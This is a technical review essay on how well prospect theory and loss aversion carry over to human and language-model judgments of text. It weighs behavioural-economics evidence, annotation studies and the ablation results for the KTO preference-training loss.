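Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) tested how well prospect theory predicts choices. They collected decisions on roughly 10,000 pairs of money gambles, far more than any earlier experiment, and trained neural networks to predict them under various theoretical constraints. Networks constrained to the form of prospect theory predicted better than those constrained to expected utility. But with this much data, the best models let the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it was paired with, which prospect theory's fixed value curve does not allow.

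### Goods, health and feelings

Rating an answer involves no odds, so evidence from choices without risk is more relevant. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) reviews this evidence and extends the value function to goods. Its main example comes from experiments with coffee mugs. Sellers received a mug and stated the lowest price they would accept for it. Choosers had no mug and stated the amount of money they would find as attractive as getting one. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some cash. The median seller wanted $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12, a ratio of 2.3. In a second experiment, the figures were $7.00 and $3.50.

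The seller, who thinks of giving up a mug, values it more highly than the chooser, who thinks of gaining one. An annotator comparing two answers is in the chooser's position, since they own neither answer and lose nothing by rejecting one. Someone who asks a language model to revise their own draft is closer to the seller. If the revision removes a sentence they liked, the loss may bother them more than gaining the same sentence would have pleased them.

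The 1991 paper also lets loss aversion differ between attributes. It cites evidence that loss aversion is stronger for safety than for money, and stronger for income than for leisure. Answers also have attributes, such as accuracy, length and tone. A reader might react sharply to a drop in accuracy and hardly at all to a drop in wit, which a single $\lambda$ applied to the overall reward could not represent.

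The figure of 1.955 also draws little on this literature. Brown and colleagues left out studies that compare buying and selling prices unless they were designed to estimate a coefficient, because converting the prices into a $\lambda$ requires further assumptions about utility. Of the 185 studies they included, 83% used money, 4% used consumer goods and only two used health.

In a well-known demonstration of reference dependence, Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) described two treatments for lung cancer, surgery and radiation, to patients, doctors and business students. Surgery offered better survival after five years but carried a 10% risk of death during treatment. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents when the figures showed how many patients survived and by 44% when they showed how many died, although the treatments were identical in both versions. Saying that ten in a hundred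 die makes perfect survival the reference point, so the immediate deaths count as losses.

This suggests that the wording of annotators' instructions could change the reference point from which they judge text. An annotator told to look for errors may use a flawless answer as the baseline, while one told to look for strengths may use a blank page. The experiments on money and the cancer study don't show how large this effect would be.

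A reader's report is closer still to how people feel after an outcome. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Deborah Kermer and colleagues (2006) asked people to predict how they would feel about winning or losing a gamble, and then to report how they actually felt. Participants expected losses to affect them more than gains of the same size. Losing affected them much less than they had predicted, partly because people are good at explaining losses away. On this account, loss aversion guides choices because people expect losses to hurt more than they usually do.

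Annotators report their reactions to an answer after reading it. If the asymmetry between gains and losses arises when people forecast their reactions, it should be weak or absent in annotators' reports.

Peter McGraw and colleagues (2010), including Kahneman, explained the missing asymmetry differently. They argued that people rate a loss against other losses and a gain against other gains, so "quite bad" and "quite good" may sit equally far from the middle of a scale even if the bad outcome has more impact. When the researchers asked people to compare gains and losses directly on a common scale, losses had more effect on their feelings. The difference tended to vanish on the usual scale from very bad to very good.

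Readers' reactions to good and bad answers may really be symmetric if Kermer and colleagues are right. On McGraw and colleagues' account, ratings could look symmetric even when the reactions are not, so a researcher would have to ask readers whether a disappointing answer bothers them more than a pleasing one pleases them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't help test either account, because they don't record how strong a reaction is.

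### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin gave the distinction between decision utility and experienced utility its standard form in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries when a person chooses, and researchers infer it from choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. Economists had often used "utility" for both, assuming that people choose what they will enjoy.

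People's memory of an experience can differ from the experience itself. In an experiment Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and added some, yet 69% of participants chose to repeat the longer one. They remembered how the episode had ended and gave little weight to how long it had lasted.

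Prospect theory's value function describes decision utility, the weight people give to outcomes when they choose. Tversky and Kahneman inferred it from choices between gambles and sure amounts, and did not ask the students how a loss of $100 felt. KTO applies the same curve to a label on a text that the labeller has already read. The labeller isn't choosing between risks, and doesn't own the text or stand to lose it.

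So the label is closer to experienced utility, specifically what Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call remembered utility, because the reader judges the answer after finishing it. If people remember text the way they remember the pain of cold water, a long answer that improves at the end might get a better label than a shorter one that ends at its worst point. KTO's value function can't represent this, because it takes one total for the whole answer and ignores the order of its parts.

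Annotators who give pairwise preferences do make a choice, but they can read both texts in full beforehand, so the outcome is not uncertain in the way a coin toss is. The features of prospect theory that depend on risk therefore barely apply, although an annotator can still judge one text as falling short of the other.

A defender of KTO could reply that the label stands in for a later decision, such as whether to keep using the product. Users who drop a service after one terrible answer would show an asymmetry in their decisions even if their ratings were symmetric. This is a reasonable argument for weighting bad answers more heavily, but it rests on the consequences of bad answers for the developer, and the money experiments don't show how large the extra weight should be.

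### Expectations as the reference point

In most money experiments, the reference point is obvious. Brown and colleagues tabulate it for 522 estimates. It is zero in 394 of them, the status quo in 60, and what the person expected in only 18. A reader judging an answer has no earlier answer to serve as the status quo, so the natural reference point is what the reader expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe the reference point in a human-aware loss this way.

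The leading economic theory of such reference points comes from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2006). A person who gets outcome $c$ after expecting $r$ has utility

$$u(c\mid r) = m(c) + \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big)$$

where $m$ is ordinary satisfaction with the outcome and $\mu$ is a gain-loss function with the shape of the prospect-theory value curve. If the person was unsure what to expect, they compare the outcome with each possibility in turn and weight each comparison by its probability. Expectations are what the person recently believed, and Kőszegi and Rabin assume that those beliefs are correct on average.

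An experiment by Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2011) supports the idea. They paid students to count zeros in tables of digits. Before starting, each student chose one of two closed envelopes, which was opened only after the work was done. One envelope contained a promise to pay the student's piece-rate earnings, and the other a promise to pay a fixed sum, which was €3 for some students and €7 for others. Students with the higher fixed sum worked longer, and many stopped exactly when their earnings matched it, so that they would be paid the same with either envelope and could not be disappointed. Other tests have given mixed results. One possible reason is that some participants are gain-seeking. The theory predicts that they will respond to expectations in the opposite direction, so averaging them with everyone else hides both responses.

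A human-aware loss shares the central idea of this theory but departs from it in three ways. First, it drops $m(c)$ and keeps only the gain-loss term. Under the theory, a reader who expected a poor answer and got a slightly better one is pleasantly surprised but still has a poor answer, whereas a human-aware loss includes only the surprise.

The loss function also compares each answer with the average of what $Q$ contains, which discards the reader's uncertainty. For example, if answers are scored from 0 to 10, a reader might think a 0 and a 10 equally likely and then get a 5. With a straight-line $\mu$ and a $\lambda$ of 2.25, the answer is a gain of 5 compared with the 0 and a loss of 5 compared with the 10, but the loss feels like 11.25. The average is −3.1, so the reader is disappointed. A human-aware loss function first averages the expectation to 5, so the same answer counts as neither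 a gain nor a loss. In this respect it is closer to the older theories of disappointment by David Bell (1985) and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1986), which compare an outcome with a single expected value.

Lastly, the two theories measure expectations in different units. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a person expects a level of satisfaction, while KTO's reference point is an average log-probability ratio. For a perfectly optimised policy the two correspond, apart from a term that depends on the prompt. KTO's exact reference point would then track the average quality of the model's own answers, which is about what an experienced user should expect. This is the strongest argument for KTO's baseline, but it is weaker during training, and weaker still when the reference point is estimated from mismatched pairs, because that estimate averages over text that no user would expect to see.

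People's expectations take time to adjust. If a developer releases a much better model, users will judge its answers against the old model's for some time, and most of the new answers will seem like gains. KTO's reference point moves with the policy at every step, so it represents a reader who knows immediately how much the model has improved.

### Loss aversion as sensible caution

A recent result suggests why loss aversion might appear in some settings and not others. Chen studied an artificial decision-maker with no psychology. It has a stock of some resource, values each unit equally, and discounts the future. If the stock reaches zero, the process ends permanently. At each step, the decision-maker can take a small safe gain or a gamble with a higher average payoff.

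In one configuration, the safe option adds 1 unit, while the gamble adds 24 with 65% probability and removes 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The best strategy is still to play safe in the 30 positions nearest to zero, where one lost gamble would be fatal. Chen then measured the ratio of how much a lost gamble lowers the decision-maker's prospects to how much a won gamble raises them. Far from zero, this ratio settled at about 2.23.

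Unequal stakes are not the main cause. Suppose a win and a loss are the same size, the chance of winning is $p$, and the discount factor is $\beta$ (a different quantity from the $\beta$ in DPO and KTO). Far from the boundary, the threat of ruin lowers the value of a position by an amount that shrinks by a constant factor $z$ with each win and grows by $1/z$ with each loss. That factor solves

$$\beta\Big[pz + \frac{1-p}{z}\Big] = 1, \qquad 0 < z < 1$$

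If the threat's disutility is currently $u$, a loss increases it by $u(1/z - 1)$ and a win reduces it by $u(1 - z)$. The ratio of the increase to the reduction is $1/z$, which always exceeds one. With $\beta = 0.95$, the ratio is 1.55 when $p$ is 0.55, 2.14 when $p$ is 0.65, and 4.34 when $p$ is 0.80. The ratio of 2.14 happens to be close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25.

When every option loses resources on average, the same decision-maker gambles near the boundary, because only a lucky win can postpone ruin. This looks like the reflection effect. Chen doesn't claim that the model explains human behaviour, and the ratio measures changes in future prospects, not the psychological coefficient. The result shows only that an irreversible failure is sufficient to produce the pattern.

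Rating an answer doesn't meet that condition. An annotator who reads a terrible answer marks it down and moves on, with the same pay and prospects as before. If human loss aversion reflects a habit of guarding against ruin, we have less reason to expect it in ratings than in decisions about savings or health. It is still possible in ratings of text, because people carry habits into situations where they serve no purpose, as the students did with their hypothetical dollars. This argument doesn't apply to users who act on a model's advice about medicine or money, because one bad answer can do them lasting damage.

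### Which features should carry over to text

Of the parts of prospect theory, reference dependence has the strongest case for applying to how people judge text. It appears in experiments with hypothetical money, mugs and descriptions of medical treatment, and it replicated in every country that Ruggeri and colleagues studied. It also doesn't depend on risk or ownership. Kahneman and Tversky justified it in 1979 by analogy with perception, where the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. For the same reason, a reader who has just seen three excellent answers should find a fair one disappointing. The experiments provide much less evidence about which reference point readers use. It could be the previous answer, the alternative on the screen, their past experience with the model or the wording of the instructions, and many answers would be gains relative to some of these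 and losses relative to others.

Diminishing sensitivity is plausible on the same perceptual grounds, since the step from a good answer to a very good one may matter less than the step from useless to usable. But we can infer little about its strength from the experiments with money. The 1992 curve was nearly straight over gains, and people's tendency to gamble over losses, which a convex curve predicts, was the least reliable of the 1979 effects. An exponent fitted to dollars also doesn't carry over to quantities measured in nats, and ratings on any scale with a top and a bottom will flatten at the ends regardless of what the reader feels.

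People may also judge good and bad answers asymmetrically, but two other causes could easily be mistaken for loss aversion. A false statement may do more harm than an extra true one does good, in which case the bad answer is a larger loss and the reward itself should reflect the difference. Annotators may also have seen an uneven range of answers, as in Walasek and Stewart's experiment.

A fixed $\lambda$ has the weakest claim to transfer to text. The coefficient varies between people, between attributes and with the range of outcomes on offer, and it may shrink or vanish when people report a reaction instead of making a choice. It is also harder to measure for text than for money. Losing $100 and winning $100 are equal in size by definition, so an experimenter can compare their effects, but nobody has a comparable unit for the quality of text. If a reader seems to react 2.25 times as strongly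 to answers below the reference point, stretching the quality scale below that point by a factor of 2.25 makes $\lambda$ exactly one. A loss-aversion coefficient for text therefore has no definite value until researchers fix a scale of quality on independent grounds.

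## Direct measurements of how people judge text

One way to measure how much better one answer is than another is to ask readers how much they would pay to replace the worse one with the better one. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum did this for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Their dataset comes closer than any other to directly measuring the value readers feel in text, but it covers only improvements, which are half of what a value function describes.

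### What readers would pay for a better answer

The pairs of answers came from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, ranked the answers in each pair and entered the most they would be willing to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For part of the dataset, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The labelers didn't pay these amounts, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing earlier research in which stated and real payments did not differ much. Pricing an answer took about 6–10% longer than ranking it.

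The prices look sensible. One labeler priced a full answer to a question about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the text "#NAME?". Replacing an accurate but chatty explanation of the nuclear family with a more formal one was priced at 0.13.

The distribution of prices has a single hump, with a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. Whitfill and Slocum count this against the Bradley-Terry model, which they take to imply logistic values. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model's logistic curve describes how choices vary on a single pair of answers, not how the gaps in quality vary from pair to pair. A histogram of thousands of pairs mixes both kinds of variation. The thin tails could reflect diminishing sensitivity, with readers feeling little difference between a large improvement and a huge one, but they could also occur because the dataset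 contains few huge improvements.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained one model on the prices and another, with DPO, on the rankings alone. When they used each model's implied rewards to predict prices outside the training data, the model trained on prices had 56% lower squared error. Part of that advantage may come from learning the scale of the prices, since DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margins between answers.

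A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the prices contain extra information. Whitfill and Slocum compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the prices identified the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

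Their theorem explains why rankings can be insufficient for choosing a model. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B gives the better answer to a question about style. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Because their rankings are identical, any algorithm that uses only rankings must pick the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more rankings doesn't solve this, but collecting prices does, because prices record how much each improvement matters to each developer.

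However, the theorem is about trade-offs between prompts, and choosing the best model doesn't require a reference point. A price, like a Bradley-Terry preference, depends only on the difference between two answers, so it can't show where the reference point lies without a separate measure of quality.

They can't show loss aversion either, because the labelers priced only improvements. Nobody asked them how much they would want in return for giving up the better answer. In the coffee-mug experiments, loss aversion appeared as the gap between what people would pay for a mug and what they would accept to give one up.

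### How earlier texts affect the next rating

If readers take their reference point from what they have just read, a good text should make the next one seem worse. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. When a score moves towards the previous score instead, they call it assimilation.

Early experiments on essay marking found contrast effects. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which college students gave mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in 146,727 scores that 88 experienced raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. After adjusting for the student's marks on other parts of the test, an essay scored about 1.8 points higher if the nine previous essays had all scored at least 16 out of 20 than if none had. Nine high scores in a row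 were rare, but an essay still scored about 0.6 points higher when four of the previous nine scores were high than when one was.

Ratings of translations show a smaller effect in the same direction. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analyzed ratings, on a 100-point scale, of how well translations preserved the original meaning. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a highly rated translation than after a poorly rated one. Among reliable annotators, the effect shrank as they worked through a batch.

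In two yes-or-no tasks in the same paper, annotators were instead less likely to give a label again right after using it. One task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and the other was to judge which of two events came first. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even a short run of labels to be balanced. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described something more like contrast. They said that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

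Ethayarajh and colleagues defend KTO's rough reference point by arguing that people judge answers against recent ones. If so, people should rate an answer lower after a good one and higher after a bad one, an effect called contrast. The largest datasets show assimilation instead, meaning that ratings shift toward the previous ones.

Assimilation in the scores doesn't rule out the account, because it could hide a contrast that readers feel. A rater may be disappointed by an essay and still choose a score close to the last one, since that number is the easiest starting point. A rater who is lenient all afternoon will also produce runs of high scores, even if no essay affects how the next is judged.

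Readers also seem to learn the range of quality as they go. In an experiment reported in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers scored the same five items in different orders. The two worst items scored lower the later they appeared, while the best scored somewhat higher. The paper's explanation is that workers rate cautiously at first in case more extreme items are still to come. This fits Walasek and Stewart's idea that people judge an amount by its rank among those they have seen, and a single reference point doesn't explain it as well.

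In *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* (2020), Liu and Han analyzed 1,840 web search sessions and found that reported satisfaction was associated with gains and losses relative to reference points. The best and last moments of a session also affected how people judged the whole session, much as the end of the cold-water trial did.

Chen, Liu and Sakai (2023), in *A Reference-Dependent Model for Web Search Evaluation*, turned this idea into formulas for scoring a page of search results. They tried five reference points and measured how closely each formula's scores tracked users' satisfaction. The table shows the rank correlation with satisfaction for the best of these formulas and for the best standard one.

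| Dataset | Best reference-point formula | Its reference point | Best standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TianGong-Qref | 0.351 | First result | 0.354 |
| THUIR1 | 0.263 | Previous result | 0.261 |
| THU-KDD19 | 0.256 | Best result so far | 0.250 |

The differences are tiny, and a different reference point works best on each dataset. Chen and colleagues also assume loss aversion when they model how soon people stop reading, but they don't estimate its strength. The results suggest that context affects satisfaction, but they don't show which reference point readers use.

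### Asymmetry and diminishing sensitivity

No published study appears to have measured whether a bad chatbot answer outweighs an equally good one. Ordinary ratings alone can't show this, because a score of 2 may be further below a reader's expectations than a score of 4 is above them.

Some evidence on diminishing sensitivity comes from *5 − 4 ≠ 4 − 3* (Liu and Han, 2023), which used 15,337 search queries to test whether the steps on a five-point satisfaction scale are equal. Liu and Han drew random pairs of queries, one rated 5 and the other 4, and measured how much the two differed in search results and user effort. They did the same for each lower pair of adjacent ratings. If satisfaction flattens as results improve, each step up the scale should require a larger improvement than the one before.

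The steps were unequal, but which steps were larger depended on the setting, the type of search and the user's goal. That is hard to reconcile with a single curve that applies everywhere. However, a curve as mild as Tversky and Kahneman's would be difficult to detect. With an exponent of 0.88, three equal steps in felt value require successive gains in quality of 1, 1.20 and 1.29. The uneven steps could also come from the measures of search quality, which may not have equal units, instead of from the users. The users were also rating lists of links, which they may judge differently from a single piece of writing.

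### Cycles and disagreement

A value function gives each answer a number, so a reader with a fixed reference point can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The majority preferences of a group can form this cycle even if each reader is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority on every pair only if there is no such cycle.

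Researchers have built models that can represent cycles in preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that scores pairs of answers instead of single answers, and the score changes sign when the answers swap places. But building such a model doesn't show that readers' preferences form cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs cycles from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness, and tests such a model on them. Nobody appears to have measured how often an individual reader's preferences between chatbot answers form a cycle.

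In a small test set for the willingness-to-pay data, labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. If they all shared one true ranking and made independent mistakes, each labeler would have judged about 79% of the pairs correctly. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes. The labelers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to report what they expected others to prefer.

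The dataset also doesn't show how strongly one person feels compared with another, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by that person's standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale and removes differences in how people use money, but it also makes someone who cares twice as much about every improvement look the same as everyone else.

Essay raters also differ in how much the previous texts affect them. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the estimated effect of nine high scores in a row ranged from 0.06 to 4.5 points across raters, and seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect. The effect was smaller for more experienced raters. Even if every reader had a reference point, a model that updated it the same way for everyone would describe many readers badly.

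### When a language model supplies the label

Language models produce many of the labels that developers train on, including those in UltraFeedback. A human-aware loss trained on such labels can reflect human biases only if the labeling model shares them or the developer adds them.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured value functions in nine chat models, but for money, not text. They asked each model how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, then had it choose between gambles and sure amounts. The loss-aversion coefficient estimated from these choices ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. Most models nearly always took the gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount.

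The results were different when the models rated one outcome at a time. The fitted exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, so even small sums got strong ratings and larger sums got only slightly stronger ones. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains at the top of the scale but equally large losses only about halfway to the bottom. In an earlier study, people doing the same task rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

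This pattern depended heavily on the prompt format. When Marks and Vollberg asked two of the models to rate all the outcomes in a single prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the value functions close to straight lines. The stronger reaction to gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. A developer could therefore get quite different value functions from the same model, depending on whether they asked for ratings one at a time or in a batch.

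A model's training also affects how it chooses between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Models trained in mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and their choices barely changed with the order of the options or with whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Both factors affected conversational models more than they affected people. Neither group of models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with human choices among the leading models was 0.42. A developer who replaces a conversational judge with a reasoning model may change the attitude to risk behind the labels as well as their accuracy.

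Presentation also affects judgments of text. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, collected 702,000 judgments of jokes, chatbot answers and summaries from three models that return choices and scores instead of prose. The models gave nearly the same verdict when asked the same question again, but changes that left the texts untouched could shift their verdicts considerably:

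- Jev gave a summary about 6 percentage points more probability of being the better one when it came second.
- Perplexity Decider changed its choice on 40% of joke pairs when a note saying which joke 80% of earlier readers preferred moved to the other joke.
- Clef Flash agreed with human preferences between summaries 74% of the time when asked for the better one, but only about 51% when asked for the worse one.

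The Clef Flash result is particularly relevant to loss aversion. Asking which summary is worse makes the judge look for faults, but a judge with a stable ranking should still pick the other summary when asked which is better. A developer who measured loss aversion by asking the model to reject bad answers could mistake inconsistency between the two questions for greater sensitivity to faults.

People may be less sensitive to presentation order than models are. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), 346 people judged which of two texts was harder to read, and the statistical test flagged only six for favoring one side of the screen. Participants averaged about 23 comparisons each, so the test could have missed milder biases. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o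 on scenarios about men and women in different professions. Presentation order had a large effect on the models' ratings but no significant effect on people's.

Models can also have cyclic preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that cycles were rarer in more capable models and more likely in models that strongly favored one position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model can mix several consistent rankings, and that its combined choices can then form cycles like those of the three readers.

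A model's labels therefore reflect what it learned from human writing, how its developers trained it afterwards and the wording of the request, rather than the value function of any particular group of people. When scores are converted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, as in Jung and colleagues' datasets, whoever chooses the cut-off also decides what counts as good. Nobody appears to have estimated a loss-aversion coefficient for a model's judgments of text, and the results on money give little reason to expect a value near 2.25.

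### What an experiment would need

An experiment could measure loss aversion for text by pricing the same change in both directions. Suppose answer B is better than answer A. One group of readers starts with A and names the sum of money that would please them as much as an upgrade to B. Another group starts with B and names the smallest sum they would accept to go back to A. The difference in quality is the same for both groups on any scale. Both groups receive money, so their feelings about paying it don't distort the comparison. If typical readers want $4 in place of the upgrade and $9 for the downgrade, the loss aversion coefficient is 2.25, assuming the value of small sums is roughly linear.

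The readers would need a reason to treat the first answer as theirs, such as revising their own writing or relying on the answer for a task with a real reward.

Measuring diminishing sensitivity requires a scale of quality that doesn't come from the ratings. For explanations, researchers could have other people read each answer and then take a test, and use the share of questions they get right as the measure of quality. Counting errors would be simpler, but a tenth error may do less harm than the first, so equal differences in the number of errors don't always mean equal differences in quality.

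The experiment must also change the reference point at random. Half the readers might see several excellent answers first and the other half several mediocre ones, before both groups judge the same set. Suppose this leads one group to expect a quality of 4 out of 10 and the other to expect 6. The 1992 function with its median parameters predicts these felt values:

| Quality of the answer | Readers who expect 4 | Readers who expect 6 |
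|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.25 | −5.92 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −2.25 |
| 7 | 2.63 | 1.00 |

Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, an improvement in quality from 5 to 7 is worth 1.63 to readers who expect 4 and 3.25 to readers who expect 6. If people have no reference point, the improvement should be worth the same to both groups. KTO's default curve also predicts almost no difference. If one point of quality corresponds to one nat, the improvement is worth 0.049 to the first group and 0.050 to the second. The experiment could therefore distinguish Tversky and Kahneman's function from KTO's version of it, which is hard to do by comparing trained models.

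Readers should judge answers by giving amounts of money or choosing between options. If they rate earlier and later answers on the same scale, their scores may drift towards the previous score and hide a contrast effect. The answers should extend equally far above and below the reference point, because unequal ranges can create apparent loss aversion. Each reader should judge enough answers for researchers to fit a separate curve for that reader, since an average curve may not describe any individual.

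Labelers using Whitfill and Slocum's interface already state how much they would pay for a better answer. Researchers could adapt it by giving some labelers the better answer first and asking how much they would want to be paid to swap it for the worse one.

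## Training experiments that change the value function

Researchers have tested value functions far more often by training models with them than by measuring how people read. In the training experiments, they change the loss, keep the data the same and check whether the trained model improves. Most of this evidence is in the KTO paper. It leaves little doubt that the shape of a loss matters for training, but it is much harder to learn anything about readers from it.

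### Human-aware losses against two that fail the definition

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested whether human-aware losses work better than others. They compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two that don't meet the definition, SLiC and conditional finetuning. They used each loss to train four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public preference datasets.

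The simplified PPO used only the answers already in the data. Instead of using a reward model, it gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. It never updated the reference model.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those that supervised finetuning would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People had written many of the targets, so a win rate of 50% was hard to reach. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained with human-aware losses reached it. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other two methods at every size, but after correction for multiple comparisons the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the four methods added much to supervised finetuning.

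The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the significant results come from just two models, both from the Llama family. The four losses also differ in many ways besides whether they are human-aware. Conditional finetuning trains the model to produce bad answers as well as good ones, after different markers. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is wide enough, and it has no reference model to limit drift. The experimenters introduced some differences themselves when they widened PPO's clipping range, added a KL penalty to keep it stable, and simplified SLiC's finetuning term because the original was slow. With two losses in each group, any of these differences could explain the gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say whether being human-aware is useful, because both groups of losses are so diverse.

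The two human-aware losses, DPO and the simplified PPO, produced models of about the same quality at six of the seven sizes, all but the largest Llama, even though their value functions treat gains and losses quite differently. DPO's curve weights a loss more heavily than an equal gain, while PPO's, with the wide clipping range, does the reverse for tokens with a positive advantage.

### Replacing KTO's curve

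A cleaner test changes one part of a single loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran these ablations by starting from Zephyr-β-SFT, a finetuned model with 7 billion parameters, and training it for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table gives results on four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA questions in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo picks the model's answer over a fixed baseline answer.

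| Loss | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO with the reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with a concave curve, $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

The scores are now out of date, since an 8-billion-parameter model in a 2025 experiment scored 79.5 on GSM8K before any preference training. The differences between the rows are still informative, though the paper gives no error margins for them. The variants score almost the same on two further benchmarks, which test general knowledge and programming. KTO also did worse than the starting model on TydiQA, so its advantage doesn't hold on every benchmark.

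Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, a moderate loss. The loss depends on how the developer prepared the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues say a developer who has already finetuned the model on the same desirable answers can set the reference point to zero, because KTO's estimate soon falls to about zero anyway. An extra stage of training wouldn't remove readers' expectations, so the estimate doesn't seem to measure them.

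*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* reports a larger benefit from a different baseline, the average reward of the answers in the batch. Adding it raised the win rate against the starting model by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points in three settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided this average because a prompt's own answers are often deliberately good or bad examples, with extreme rewards, so they used mismatched answers instead. Both results fit the simpler idea that a baseline helps by keeping examples on the steep part of the curve, but neither experiment measured what readers expect.

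Replacing the curve did more damage than removing the reference point. The likely reason is the slope of each curve, which sets how hard an example pushes on the model. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and two kinds of example. In one, the policy already agrees strongly with the label, so a good answer is 40 nats above the reference point or a bad one is 40 nats below it. In the other, the policy disagrees with the label by the same distance. As a share of each curve's maximum, the push is:

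| Curve | Policy agrees with the label by 40 nats | Policy disagrees by 40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (KTO) | 7% | 7% |
| $\log\sigma$ | 2% | 98% |
| Straight line | 100% | 100% |

The sigmoid and the concave curve differ mainly on examples that contradict the model, where the concave curve pushes harder. A strong push does harm when the label is wrong, as some of UltraFeedback's synthetic labels may be. With the straight line, the push never weakens, so training can always reduce the loss further by making an improbable bad answer even less probable. This may be why the BBH score collapsed.

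The model trained with the straight-line value function still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 10.3 to 7.8, and on GSM8K, by 42.0 to 40.0, so its low BBH score may not reflect damage to the model as a whole. BBH gives credit only for exact matches, and the model may have stopped giving its final answers in the required form.

These results weaken the case for crediting KTO's success to prospect theory. The 1992 function is nearly straight except near the reference point. Of the three curves in the ablation, the straight line is therefore the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's in curvature, and it had by far the worst BBH score. The ablations don't include the 1992 function, but it would keep updating the model on examples it had already learned, much as the straight line does.

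The ranking of the curves also doesn't hold everywhere, and a change that lowers the score by ten points in one setup can help in another. Using $\log\sigma$ as the value function makes KTO a close relative of Binary Classifier Optimization, which beat KTO in Jung and colleagues' experiments and in Haldar and colleagues' safety tests.

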